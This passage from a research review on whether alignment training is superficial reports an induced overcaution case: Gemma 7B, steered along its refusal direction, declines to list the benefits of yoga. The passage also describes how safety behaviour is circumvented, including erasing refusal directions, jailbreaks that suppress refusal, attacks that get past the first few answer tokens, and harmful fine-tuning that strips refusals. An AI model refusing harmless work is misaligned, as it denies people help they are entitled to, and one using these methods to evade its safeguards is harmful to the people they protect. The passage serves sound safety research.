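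Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Overall performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would raise the score by a factor of about 1.8. The curve can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the researchers fitted it to only a handful of dataset sizes.

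This is good evidence that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, because training might also make an existing ability more reliable. One of the researchers' results supports this explanation. They asked Llama-3 8B about news events from after its pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and this rose to 32% after training on multi-step questions that contained no newer facts. The training can't have supplied the missing facts, so it must have helped the model make better use of what it knew, or guess better.

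Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so critics could read it as predicting that performance would level off quickly. Their own definition includes a target score, so a task can need little information to reach a moderate score and far more to reach a high one. On this reading, LIMA and its critics are mostly describing different parts of the same curve relating score to information.

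Comparing scores before and after training can't settle whether a model learned something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one by how much a model absorbs along the way. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here ℓ is the number of bits the model needs to predict the answer yᵢ to example xᵢ before it has trained on that example. The sum covers all n examples, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example.

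Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting at 5 bits per example and finishing at 1. The first model stays at 5 bits for ten examples and then drops to 1. It needs 10 × 5 + 90 × 1 = 140 bits, so its EDL is 140 − 100 = 40 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 3 bits per example, so its EDL is 300 − 100 = 200 bits. Tests before and after training would show identical gains, but the second model absorbed five times as much information. We would expect the first model's quick drop if it already had the ability.

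Donoway and colleagues develop the measure through theorems and toy models. They note that it is unclear how a network's parameter count relates to its effective complexity, which is one reason to measure bits during training. Anyone could calculate EDL for LoReFT from its losses during the first pass through the training data and its loss on a held-out test set.

The random-token test rules out a strict version of the second step, in which the model already holds everything the behaviour needs.

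The claim that alignment "only selects" also needs care. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so every possible answer is in some sense already available, and producing any answer is a kind of selection. Selection can also be very difficult. A 13-parameter TinyLoRA with 208 bits has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, or about 4 × 10⁶², and training has to find one that works when nearly all of them are probably useless.

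### A small substitute for ordinary training

Very different changes to a model can produce the same score, so a small edit that produces a behaviour doesn't show that ordinary training made a small change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises this objection to earlier work with prompts and small training sets. That work shows that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

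The paper retrains only the model's output layer and counts whatever the model can then do as superficial. Reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed more than a retrained output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that knowledge can be present in a model even if a single linear layer can't extract it. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

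Two models with similar scores on one measure can differ greatly on others. For example, Ferrao and colleagues' adapter beat full fine-tuning on preference loss but solved no maths problems.

The size of the update needed for a behaviour also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. If size measured depth, the same improvement in arithmetic would be hundreds of times deeper under supervised training than under reinforcement learning.

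Conversely, training every weight doesn't necessarily make a large change. LIMA was trained this way on about 750,000 tokens, which fit in about 11 million bits at no more than 15 bits per token. Someone with the original model, the training code and those 11 million bits could recreate LIMA, so its training can't have added more information than that, apart from the code.

LIMA has about 250,000 times as many trained parameters as LoReFT, whose parameters can hold 4.2 million bits. But the maximum amounts of information the two could have added are within a factor of three of each other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same point about GSM8K, whose training data takes about 30 million bits, while the smallest model they trained has about 3 billion parameters.

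There is a reasonable case that fine-tuning of this kind adds little information compared with pretraining. But the evidence for it comes from the size of the training data and doesn't depend on the existence of interventions with very few trained parameters.

### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the most striking evidence that a simple mechanism can control a safety behaviour, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used harmful and harmless requests to compute a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction from a model's representations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

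These models had been through their developers' full alignment training, so a large training effort can produce a behaviour that depends on one direction. We therefore learn little about how much of the model is involved in the behaviour, or how much training it took, from the fact that one direction can turn it off.

The comparison fits later research on what the direction does. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for recognising that a request is harmful and another for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model's representations still mark the request as harmful. Editing the refusal direction can therefore leave intact much of what the model learned about harmful requests.

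*Minionese* also describes a challenge to the idea that refusal has just one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal and that form cones in representation space.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including declining to help with crime, asking for missing information and explaining that a model has no body. On Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

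Those figures show that the directions differ but are related, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. The method may exaggerate the similarity, since the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests when computing most of the directions, which gives those directions a shared component.

Steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction did change the style of the refusal. But erasing the direction for safety refusals left some other kinds of refusal partly intact, so those kinds must also depend on something else. Joad and colleagues also found a core of sparse-autoencoder features common to many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to particular kinds.

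Controlling a behaviour can therefore take fewer directions than the model uses to produce it. A steering vector changes how readily the model refuses, but Joad and colleagues' results suggest that it misses much of the structure behind refusal.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training can also be shallow in that it affects only a small part of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, noticed that chat models begin almost all their refusals the same way. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 Chat 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

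They then forced base models, which have had no safety training, to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama-2 7B, and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma 7B. Pretraining had evidently taught both models how to continue a refusal, which is good evidence for the second step of the argument.

This result doesn't show that the models could identify which requests to refuse, because the researchers made that choice for them by adding the refusal opening only to harmful requests. Starting an answer about yoga with the same words would presumably produce a refusal too. A well-aligned model has to determine for itself which requests to refuse.

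To find where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on a fixed set of harmful answers. At each position, they calculated the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where p(w) is the chat model's probability for the next token w, and q(w) is the base model's. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would. This helps explain why attacks that get a model past its usual opening often succeed.

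This result measures what ordinary safety training did, so it is much better evidence of shallowness than a small substitute for that training would be. But it covers only harmful answers from two old models, so it doesn't show that chat training leaves the later tokens of ordinary answers unchanged.

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data. People don't normally write examples in which an assistant begins to give harmful help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at stopping there. When the researchers added training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the chat model differed from the base model further into the answer and often resisted attacks better. Changing the examples made the safety training deeper in this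 sense and didn't require more trained parameters.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change near the start of the answer but replaces the refusal opening with an assessment of the request, followed by a decision that determines how the model continues. The model's predictions differ from the unaligned model's throughout the assessment, differ most around the decision, and differ less afterwards. The paper concludes that this removes the single weak point that attackers exploit. These differences alone can't establish that, because they show where training changed the model's predictions, not whether an attacker could change the decision. Still, the design is a reason not to assume that a change near the start of the answer must be crude.

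The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how far into an answer their effect will reach. A tiny intervention that changed a single prompt token made LLaMA-7B recite a whole passage of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, while full alignment training left Llama-2 Chat's safety concentrated in the first few words of its answers.

### How easily alignment comes undone

Alignment can be fragile even when a developer has trained all the weights. Qi and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on harmful examples removed most of Llama-2 Chat's refusals. That training had the largest effect on the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could shift those probabilities, the model kept more of its refusals.

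Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for this fragility in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. In their theory, a model compresses several datasets at once, and new training damages its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a million times as large as the alignment data, new training would erode the alignment roughly a million times as fast as it erodes what the model learned in pretraining.

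Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its earlier behaviour than forwards. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained one checkpoint on another's answers. Going back produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as training data, and some answers are easier to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model had to change less.

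The second experiment is more relevant to depth. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behaviour, then on fewer examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desired training behaved better at first, but they lost the behaviour faster and ended up worse after the reverse training. If that result is general, a developer can't make alignment more durable just by adding more of the same data. It doesn't contradict the success with deeper refusals of Qi and colleagues, who used a different kind of example.

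The best argument for linking small budgets with fragility comes from comparing models of different sizes. Ji and colleagues found that larger Qwen models lost the trained behaviour faster at first, as did TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach most of their best performance. Strong pretraining may therefore reduce the size of the update needed to bring out a behaviour, while also making that behaviour easier to lose.

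That remains a conjecture. The two studies trained different behaviours in different models, and neither tested whether a behaviour disappears faster when it comes from a small update than from a large one. The largest model in Ji and colleagues' comparison by size had 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular distribution of data and that they haven't tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. In their theory, durability depends on the amount of data, and the formula for how fast alignment erodes doesn't include the number of trained parameters.

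How easily alignment can be removed is also a poor measure of how much there was to remove. For example, a single command can erase a hard disk, however much data it holds.

### Cheap changes can be good or bad

An edit that makes a model behave worse can be as small as one that makes it behave better, so an edit's size doesn't show whether it is an improvement. The vector that makes a chat model refuse questions about yoga is the same size as one that might make it more honest. BiPO's vector could prevent harmful answers when subtracted and cause them when added. Each of these edits causes only one kind of bad behaviour, so they don't show that a tiny edit can make a model misbehave across unrelated tasks.

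The same is true of abilities. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a dangerous ability is already latent in a model, people with few resources may be able to bring it out. Evidence that pretraining supplies nearly everything is therefore both reassuring and worrying, because it suggests that useful behaviour and misuse both take few resources.

The word "alignment" can make this difference easy to miss. To avoid confusion with the AI safety literature, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that a model is "adapted" to a task, and keep "alignment" only in the hypothesis's established name. Their tasks were maths, translation and following explicit instructions. A short program for any of these is evidence about how easily a model can learn the task, but not about what the model will do when a user's request conflicts with someone else's safety.

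*LIMA* includes a small test of such conflicts. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples involved harmful or hostile requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 new sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the malice was implicit. Thirty prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that the model had learned to refuse requests that looked harmful and was worse at working out what a user intended, even though training had updated all 65 billion weights.

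Measuring bits instead of parameters wouldn't solve the problem either. Donoway and colleagues show that what a model learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to its expected performance. Suppose a safety rule saves 20 bits on each request it applies to, and it applies to one request in 10,000. It contributes 0.002 bits per request on average. A measure based on typical requests would barely register the rule, even if mistakes on those rare requests would do the most harm.
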